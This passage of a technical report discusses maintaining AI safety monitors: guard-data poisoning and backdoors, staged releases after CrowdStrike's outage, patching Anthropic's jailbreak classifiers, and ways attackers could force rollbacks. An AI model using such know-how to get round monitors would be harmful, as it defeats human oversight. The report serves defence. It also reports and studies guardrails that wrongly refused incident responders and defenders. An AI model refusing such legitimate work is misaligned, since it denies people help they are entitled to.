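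The joint guidance recommends adding enough clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. The 250-document study, published five months later, casts doubt on this advice. In its experiments, mixing in more clean data made little difference, although training on clean data after the poisoned data weakened some backdoors.

Clean data are also useful for other repairs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defences applied after training use a small clean dataset to detect poisoned models or restore their normal behaviour.

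It is hard to know which snapshot is clean. Source records show when a suspicious account first contributed, but the attacker may have used other accounts earlier. If the developers keep snapshots for three months and the poison arrived four months ago, they have no clean copy to return to. Keeping snapshots for longer creates a privacy problem, because logged traffic can contain private conversations that the company has promised to delete. A separate hash for each example would let the developers delete those conversations and still verify the rest. If the foundation model itself contains the backdoor, restoring a snapshot of the guard's own data won't remove it.

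An older snapshot also lacks the jailbreaks that the developers have discovered since, so a guard trained on it may miss attacks that the current guard catches. While they check the newer data, the developers can run both guards and block a request if either one flags it. The older guard wasn't trained on the poisoned data, so it may catch harmful requests that the backdoor makes the newer one miss. Running both takes more compute and will block more harmless requests, which is easier to accept for a few days than for months.

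## A faulty update to a security monitor: CrowdStrike in July 2024

A retrained guard model must be sent to the machines that will run it, and a faulty update can do great damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them failed. The file was genuine and came through the proper channel, so a signature check would have accepted it. CrowdStrike's engineers had made an error, which the company's *Technical Details* called a "logic flaw".

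### What the Falcon sensor does

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on customers' computers. The sensor watches what other programs do, such as starting new processes or changing files, and can stop programs that look malicious. A safety monitor does roughly the same job for a foundation model.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it runs there so that it can see activity across the whole system, block a harmful action before it is complete, and start early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. But a serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can usually close an ordinary program that fails and carry on.

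One of the two ways CrowdStrike updates its sensor is through a sensor release, which contains code and machine-learning models. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company runs automated and manual tests on each release, then deploys it on its own computers, then releases it to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

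A content file holds detection rules, not code. The sensor's existing code applies these rules, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without a new sensor release. In July 2024, a program called the Content Validator checked these files, but they did not go through a staged rollout, and customers had less control over when they arrived. CrowdStrike also has each sensor release certified through a Microsoft testing programme, but those tests use the content files that are current at the time, so they do not cover a file written five months later.

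### The twenty-first field

In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which programs on one computer exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every check that could have revealed the mismatch missed it:

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the mismatch |
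|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The code and the rule definition | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | 12 fixed test cases | Every case accepted any value in field 21 |
| Stress test, 5 March | A test rule under heavy use | The rule accepted any value |
| Live use, March to July | Four earlier rules | None of them used field 21 |
| Content Validator, 19 July | The two new rules | It relied on the definition, which promised 21 values |

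The missing value caused no problem as long as a rule accepted any value in field 21. On 19 July, one of the two new rules required a particular value there. The sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to cope with faulty content, but the sensor could not recover from this error.

CrowdStrike had released the rules partly because the four earlier ones had worked, but those successes were no evidence about a field that none of the four had used.

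CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Many of these kept restarting and crashing, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of sensors were back online.

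CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that attackers could not use the bug to run their own code remotely or gain extra privileges on these computers. The company says that outside experts reviewed this analysis.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the build process compare it with the number of fields. It also added a bounds check, which confirms that an item exists before the sensor reads it, so a similar mistake in a rule should no longer crash the computer. CrowdStrike added tests that use a specific value in every field, and it now tests every new rule instead of only the first of each type.

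Content files now have a staged rollout too. CrowdStrike first sends a new rule to a small test group (a canary), then to larger and larger groups (rings). After each step, it collects data on crashes, performance and false alarms before continuing, and it withdraws the rule if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose where and when they receive content updates. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

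If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The fault would have been obvious quickly, because it crashed each computer the next time Windows reported that programs were exchanging data. A small first stage helps only if the rollout waits for the results. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so a rollout that widened automatically every hour would have reached its second stage before the withdrawal. Even 85,000 crashed computers would be a serious incident, so there is good reason to start with the company's own machines.

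Microsoft's *Windows security* extended the principle to other suppliers. Security companies in Microsoft's partner programme are to release all product updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the effects.

### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Staging limits how many computers a bad update reaches, and Microsoft has also tried to limit the damage such an update can do to each one. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) reports that customers and security companies at a September 2024 meeting asked for ways to do more security work outside the kernel. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that a private test version of this capability would follow in July.

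Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) reported that the finished platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Windows itself now collects information about files, processes and system settings and passes it to the security product. The product runs like an ordinary program and can have Windows block an action. If the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has ways to restore the system.

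Security companies are only beginning to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned security products from the kernel, and that CrowdStrike will add the platform to its kernel protections instead of replacing them. A product that runs outside the kernel can still freeze or apply a wrong rule.

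Developers of a safety monitor face a similar choice over whether to run the guard in the same process as the foundation model. If they do, a crash in the guard can take down the whole service. If the guard runs in a separate process, it can crash alone, and what happens next depends on whether the operator chose to fail open or fail closed. A separate process does not prevent the errors that an incorrect rule causes.

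### Treating rules, thresholds and prompts like code

CrowdStrike stressed that the faulty file was "configuration data", not code. That was accurate, but the sensor's code acted on the data, and this caused the crash. A safety monitor's code acts on its rules, thresholds and prompts in the same way.

Suppose a guard model scores each request in four categories, and an engineer adds a fifth by editing the model's prompt, without changing any code. The program that reads the scores is still written for four. It might ignore the fifth score, in which case the new category would never lead to a block. Or it might reject the whole reply as malformed. A monitor that fails closed on malformed replies, like the *PolicyGuard* filter, would then block every request.

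A new threshold or prompt therefore needs the same release process as new code. The operator should also test and release the code, prompt, rules and thresholds together as one numbered version, because tests of the old combination don't cover the new one.

### A release sequence for a safety monitor

An operator could release each new version in these steps, with the percentages adjusted to the size of the service:

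| Step | What happens | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | The new version runs on known cases and damaged files | Crashes and known cases that it judges wrongly |
| Shadow mode | The new version judges live traffic, but the old one decides | Unexpected disagreements and slow replies |
| Small share | The new version decides for 1% of traffic | Faults that appear only when its decisions take effect |
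| Health checks | A program compares this 1% with the rest | Rising errors, delays and false alarms |
| Wider release | The share grows to 10%, 50% and 100%, with a wait each time | Rare faults and those that affect only some customers |
| Rollback | The old version returns if a check fails | Nothing new, but it shortens the damage |

The automatic tests should load the new version in the same program that will run it live. CrowdStrike's validator was a separate program from the sensor, and it was built for a different number of values than the sensor gave each rule. A test in the real sensor with a specific value in field 21 would have caused the crash in the laboratory.

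A new version of a guard running in shadow mode blocks nothing, but it can still crash. If CrowdStrike had tried its new rule in a shadow mode inside the kernel, the computers would still have failed. The shadow copy therefore needs its own process, with limits on memory and computing time. Running two guards also takes more computing power, though an operator can reduce this by sending the shadow copy only a sample of the traffic. Shadow mode cannot show how users respond to a block, for example by rephrasing the request and trying again, which is one reason to follow it with a small live stage.

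Some faults are easier to detect in the small stage than others. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A 1% stage handles about 4,200 requests an hour. If the old version wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it raises about 42 false alarms an hour at that volume. If the new version wrongly flags 2%, it will raise about 83, and the difference will be clear within an hour or two.

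A rise in the miss rate is much harder to see. The same 1% stage gets about 100 harmful requests a day. A guard that misses 5% of them blocks 95 and one that misses 10% blocks 90, a difference that ordinary daily variation could easily hide. Operators should therefore send planted test cases through the new version at this stage. Among 1,000 harmful test cases, the two guards would miss about 50 and 100, a large enough difference for engineers to act on.

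Health checks also have to count machines that have stopped reporting. A check that counted only error messages might have found few problems on 19 July. CrowdStrike measured the recovery by comparing the number of connected sensors with the number before the update. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes a dashboard for its Defender security products that lists devices with a poor connection or none, and marks each device's updates as current, out of date or unknown. A program that controls a rollout should treat "unknown" as a failure and stop the rollout.

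Each stage should last longer than the slowest important check. Some faults are also easier to detect at certain times of day. If a new rule wrongly blocks ordinary requests in Japanese, a one-hour stage in the middle of the night in Japan may not reveal it.

Rollback must work even if the new version is broken. CrowdStrike's servers stopped offering the bad file after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashed every time it started could not easily fetch a good one. Engineers can avoid this with a safety monitor by keeping its previous version on each machine. A small separate program starts the new version and returns to the previous one if it receives no signal within, say, two minutes that the new version is working. Engineers should practise rolling back during the 1% stage, because an untested rollback may fail when they need it. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its plans after the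 outage.

### Closing a dangerous gap quickly

The full sequence can take days, and attackers may not wait that long. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) describes a newly disclosed flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Researchers built a working attack on the flaw in about a day. Nearly two weeks after the disclosure, about 29 million services were still vulnerable, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike created its fast content updates for this kind of situation.

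One way to release a fix quickly is to limit what it can affect. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the small computers that control parts of a car, where an ordinary update can require months of renewed safety checks. The system runs a patch only for the tasks that developers have named, using running time reserved for each of those tasks. Developers can then check the affected tasks instead of the whole system. The team tested the design on automotive hardware with real vulnerabilities, but left certification to car manufacturers and their suppliers.

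Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a similar approach in Vulnerability Shielding, a feature of Microsoft Defender. Until a company installs the proper patch, Defender can restrict network connections or permissions that an attacker would need. It first simulates their effect on 90 days of the company's real activity. An administrator normally has to approve the restrictions, but Defender can apply them by itself during a detected attack. It removes them once the patch is in place. The feature was still in public preview in November 2026.

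For a safety monitor, the equivalent is a temporary rule that can only add blocks. It might block one known jailbreak pattern, or one command that an agent should not run, and leave every other decision to the existing guard. As long as the rule does not crash, it cannot let through anything that the monitor previously blocked, so engineers can concentrate on testing for crashes and false alarms. Instead of waiting a day in shadow mode, they can run the rule on recorded traffic, which takes minutes if many machines share the work. They could then apply the rule to 1% of traffic for 15 minutes and 10% for another 15 before deploying it everywhere. A change that loosens the monitor should go through the full sequence.

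Even a short staged release is usually worth the delay. Suppose an emergency rule meant to stop a jailbreak is faulty and blocks every request, and the engineers take 78 minutes to withdraw it, as CrowdStrike did. A service with 10 million requests a day would lose about 540,000 of them if the rule were released everywhere at once, but only about 5,400 if health checks held it at 1% of traffic. If the jailbreak works 100 times an hour, half an hour of staging would let through about 50 more harmful requests.

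Fifty may still be too many if a single success could do irreversible damage. In that case the operator can switch off the affected feature, such as an agent's access to a particular tool, until the rule has passed its stages. Some customers lose the feature for half an hour, but engineers have already tested the switch, whereas the emergency rule is new.

### Rolling back without reopening a hole

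Operators need old versions to undo a bad update, but an attacker would also like to return the monitor to a version with a known weakness. Expiry dates and version numbers in signed update lists make it harder for an outsider to force such a rollback. They don't stop the operator's own engineers from removing an important fix when they roll back a faulty version.

Microsoft deals with part of this problem through Known Issue Rollback, which Microsoft (2025) presents as a way to get a computer working again quickly after a Windows update causes trouble. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* explains that the tool can undo one change and leave the update's other protections in place. A monitor's operator can do the same with rules and thresholds by giving each change its own switch. Engineers should also release security fixes separately from other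 changes, so that they can remove a faulty feature without undoing a fix.

A fix made by retraining a guard model can't be turned off separately from the model's other changes. Suppose version 8 of a guard catches a jailbreak that version 7 misses, but also turns out to block ordinary medical questions. Before releasing version 8, the operator can prepare a fallback that pairs version 7 with a temporary rule against that jailbreak. If version 8 fails, the monitor returns to this fallback instead of to version 7 alone. If version 8 instead runs well for, say, two weeks, the operator stops allowing rollback to version 7 alone. Doing so on the first day would be risky because the fallback might be faulty.

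Attackers could also exploit automatic rollback. If the monitor returns to an older version whenever replies become slow, an attacker could force a rollback by flooding the new version with long requests. The automatic system should therefore roll back only to versions on the permitted list and alert an engineer each time. It should also compare the new version with the old one under the same load, since a flood of long requests would probably slow both.

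## Patching a trained guard model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

CrowdStrike's engineers repaired their sensor by correcting a number and adding a bounds check. When a guard model lets a harmful request through, its engineers have no such number to correct, so they have to retrain the model or add safeguards around it.

Anthropic has described how it patches its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of guard models that monitor conversations with its Claude models. The classifiers began as a defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly any question in a forbidden field. Anthropic concentrates on these because it expects a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

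### From a written list to a trained filter

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the guard should allow and what it should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the guard should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is allowed keeps the guard from refusing harmless questions that sound like forbidden ones.

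Developers turn the list into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and a model recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks or invents new ones.
3. The developers add harmless examples collected from contractors.
4. They fine-tune one language model to judge what the user sends and another to judge what Claude writes.

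After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If this score crosses the threshold, the reply stops there.

### What the 2025 tests found

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

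Anthropic then built an improved version and ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against it. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Human attackers eventually broke through the classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four needed about 50 hours each on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was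 good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could repair them as it spotted attacks.

### The 2026 version

Later testing exposed a design weakness. Each filter saw only one side of the conversation, but some harm shows only when the two sides are read together. More training examples would probably not have fixed this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads each reply alongside the request.

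The combined filter used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a first check that needs little compute in front of it. In the final design, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of real traffic, to a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the guard's at 0.45.

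The table compares the four designs. In it, "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
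| Combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then combined filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is beyond doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is based on finding only one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine.

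Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on 1 January 2026.

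Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Although the bounty testers found no full universal jailbreak for the previous design, experts outside the bounty programme later found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

By mid-2026, Anthropic was using classifiers against cyberattacks as well, on its model Claude Fable 5.

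### A fault without a line number

One report in the first 2025 test initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the content correctly, but the surrounding software kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens. Because this was an ordinary software bug, an engineer could find the code that let the text through, correct it and write a test that fails if the bug returns.

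If the classifier itself gives a harmful request a low score, engineers can train it on more examples of what it missed, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. But they do not choose which weights change or what else the change affects. A model that learns to block 500 rewordings of one request may also learn to block a related harmful request that nobody reported. It may also start blocking a pharmacist's legitimate question that shares some vocabulary with the examples, or stop catching an attack it used to catch. A code fix can break old cases too, but a programmer can usually trace which functions depend on the changed line, and so has some idea where to look.

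Engineers therefore have to test a patched guard model to find out what the patch changed, and the tests have to cover much more than the reported fault.

### From a report to a repair

One way Anthropic learns of weaknesses is by paying outsiders to report universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Rewards range from $1,500 to $26,000, with larger sums for more general jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is also meant to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Some rounds, as described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, cover classifiers that the company has not yet released, when faults are easiest to deal with.

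Government testing is a second way to find weaknesses in the guard. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes Anthropic's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The two teams found blind spots that led to targeted improvements, and they built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic also hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and it runs slower, more accurate classifiers over past conversations to look for attacks that the live guard missed.

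Someone then has to determine which component failed in each report and decide how urgent it is. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only overcome the model's own refusals and had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. If so, retraining the classifiers would not have fixed the problem. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, which is one argument for a public severity scale.

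In 2026, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale for cybersecurity, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level is based on the sum of four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it.

The first score depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. It now rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to rank harm, but a zero rating does not mean the guard is sound. The same gap could later let through something worse, so the reported jailbreak should still go into the test suite.

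Reproducing a bypass report means repeating the bypass on the version the reporter used, and preferably on other models too. When a bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards was reported in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that several other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same result. It concluded that the report exposed no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5. It still worked with the US government on a fix and trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour.

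Anthropic then retrains the guard on machine-written variations of the attack, using the Rapid Response method that Huang and colleagues poisoned in their experiment. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of dissimilar ones.

The retrained guard then has to pass regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Cunningham and colleagues took two precautions in their experiments that are useful for such tests. They drew their test set of about 7,000 exchanges only from testers whose work had never entered the training data, so a classifier could not score well based on a tester's familiar style. They also set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, before comparing how many attacks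 each one missed. Otherwise, a new version can look better merely because it blocks more of everything.

A useful test suite would contain every earlier report, variations of the new one kept out of training, and harmless requests close to the boundary. After a repair involving a restricted chemical, for example, it should include questions about school chemistry and household cleaners. The new version then goes through the usual staged release.

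The last step is to confirm that the vulnerability is fixed on the live system. The person who reported it is a good person to test the fix, because they know how they would vary the attack. The grading software also needs checking. In the February 2025 demonstration, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for one question. Such refusals should count as inconclusive, as timeouts and failed builds do in *P2PATCH*.

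Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report says that adjustments to the classifiers can often be made in 1 to 10 days, while faults that require a new design take weeks to months. The change from two filters to one was such a redesign. XOOMAR, writing on the developer site DEV Community, reported that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after a US order prompted by fears of a jailbreak. The model returned with the improved classifier about three weeks later, though the training itself may have taken much less time.

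### A rule, a new threshold or retraining

Retraining is the most thorough repair and usually the slowest. An operator who needs a faster fix can add a narrow rule or lower the score at which the guard blocks.

| Repair | Likely time | What it can catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | Hours | The reported attack and close copies | A reworded attack may get past it |
| Lower threshold | Minutes, plus tests | Requests the guard already found somewhat suspicious | More false alarms on every topic |
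| Retraining | Days to weeks | The attack, its variations and perhaps its relatives | Old cases can break unexpectedly |

Lowering the threshold does not stop an attack that the guard gives a very low score. If a harmful request scored 0.05, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would still let it through. Even when a lower threshold does help, it can block surprisingly many harmless requests, because they are so much more common than harmful ones.

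Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A change to the guard raises its detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 950 | 50 more |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 20,000 more |
| Share of blocks that were right | 1 in 12 | 1 in 33 | |

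The operator wrongly blocks about 400 requests for each additional harmful one it catches. That would be unreasonable for mild profanity but may be justified for biological weapons, particularly if the 50 additional harmful requests all come from one person with a working jailbreak. The average detection rate doesn't show which requests the change catches, so reviewers should examine those 50 directly.

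The harm from blocking a harmless request also depends on what happens to the user next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when the biology classifier blocks a request, the request goes to a less capable model, so a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, setting the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic later updated the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions.

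Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better guard can reduce both. The combined filter of 2026 had fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than the separate filters and refused fewer real requests. So it usually makes sense to keep a rule or a lower threshold only until engineers have retrained the guard and it catches the same cases without it.

### The Alignment Flywheel

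In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a design in which most safety repairs would touch only a small part of the system, making them easier to review. One component, the proposer, suggests a reply or an action. A separate "safety oracle" scores the suggestion, and an enforcement program then allows it, blocks it, asks for a revision or sends it for review. When the oracle makes a mistake, engineers correct the oracle without changing the proposer.

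One team looks for failures, a second confirms that each one breaks a written rule, and a third groups them into families so that one correction can deal with many reports. Cases that the oracle confidently called safe get priority because the system would have let them through without review. The corrections then go out in signed packages called governance batches, which operators can release in stages and roll back. A batch can hold several small corrections and new thresholds, along with regression test results.

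The design also records how thoroughly people have checked each type of case. For example, if a hospital's assistant drafts a reply about a drug's side effects and reviewers have examined few such replies, the draft goes to a person even if the oracle is confident that it is safe. An ordinary guard model's score doesn't include this information, so the guard can be confident about a kind of request that nobody has tested.

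Malomgré and Simoens have tried the design only in two small demonstrations. In the first, the oracle was a learned map of acceptable positions in three-dimensional space. It wrongly counted 4,927 grid points as acceptable, and 12 rounds of corrections removed all of these errors while keeping all 783 points that it had right. The second used 15 cases from a simulated patient portal. The system initially referred nine of them for review. After two batches of corrections it referred none, allowing nine and blocking six. But the researchers measured progress on the same 15 cases throughout, so the result does not show how the corrected system would handle a new one. They do not claim that the design is safe for production or clinical use.

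Small corrections worked in the first demonstration because every error had coordinates, and the software could calculate which neighbouring points a correction would affect. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate which requests in ordinary language a correction would affect. The proposal offers a good way to package, approve and undo repairs to a guard model, but it does not make the effects of retraining easier to predict.

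Constitutional Classifiers already fit part of this plan, since Anthropic can retrain the guard model without changing Claude. The probe is an exception because it reads the internal numbers of one particular Claude model, so a new Claude model presumably needs a new probe, with its own tests.

### Can a set of guardrails ever be complete?

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no number of repairs can remove every weakness, because any finite set of guardrails leaves some harmful prompts that will get past it. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

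The proof adapts a later version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x". There are only finitely many programs that short, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompt.
2. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one such prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and all proofs until it found that case, and print the prompt.
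3. The search program is short. Apart from a fixed set of instructions it only has to contain n, and even a billion takes just 30 bits to write down.
4. So a program shorter than n bits prints the prompt, which contradicts what the checker proved. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, even where it is true.

The unprovable statement concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guard could be unable to prove anything about program lengths and still recognise every harmful prompt. As an extreme example, a guard that blocks everything is useless but lets no harmful prompt through. The theorem therefore does not establish that every set of guardrails lets some harmful prompt through. The analogy with Gödel is also loose because a guard model estimates a score rather than proving that a prompt is harmful, and it can be right without a proof.

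Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete table of correct verdicts could exist in principle. But nobody could compile it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of just 100 tokens. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so they would dispute some entries. These are better reasons than Gödel's theorem to expect that guards will keep missing harmful prompts.

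*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related impossibility theorem for systems that decide what AI agents may do. If the claim in its title holds, a gate that admits only programs it can certify as safe must make the opposite error and reject some safe ones.

Vassilev advises searching continually for new harmful prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them. This advice is sound, and the test results support it better than the theorem does, since testers found at least one serious weakness in each of the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. But updates can also block harmless requests, and these errors add up. If each new rule wrongly blocks 0.01% of harmless requests and the rules seldom overlap, 30 rules will block about 0.3%, or some 30,000 in every 10 million. An operator who keeps adding rules therefore has to measure what each one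 blocks and delete the rules that the retrained guard no longer needs.

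## Errors within the monitor: blocked incident responders and unequal treatment of speakers

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security staff tried to work out what the agents had done, but the safety guardrails on commercial AI models blocked them, according to Kumari in *Decoded*. The guardrails were running as their developers intended, and nobody had tampered with them, but they misclassified the defenders' requests.

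The staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted language models to reconstruct their order, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting the intruders' actual commands and attack code. The providers' guardrails rejected the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

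The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis then took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the intruders' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers or disclose how many requests they had blocked, so we can't tell from this case how common such errors are.

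In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who objected to tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag the account of the person who submits it. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. In its own disclosure, the company was milder and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

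The request was hard for the guardrails to classify because an attacker could submit the same log and ask how to do better next time. Anthropic makes a similar point about Fable 5, which blocks some everyday security work, such as developing an exploit. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful uses differ mainly in who is doing the work and with what authorization, and it expected to keep blocking such work until it could better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

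### How often models refuse to help defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error with 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

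The models most often refused requests about system hardening (43.8%), which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and malware analysis (34.3%). They never refused log analysis, the task that got Hugging Face's staff blocked. The students' log questions contained little attack-related language, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of real attack commands.

The wording of a prompt made a large difference:

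| Prompts compared | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorization, among prompts with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The last row is striking but weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization. When the researchers removed the statements of authorization from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

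The models seem to react to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, not just to attack vocabulary. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given a refused prompt and an answered one, a program that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a statement of authorization would identify the refused one about 57% of the time, little better than guessing. A program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning would identify it about 83% of the time. Telling defenders to avoid certain words would therefore probably help only a little.

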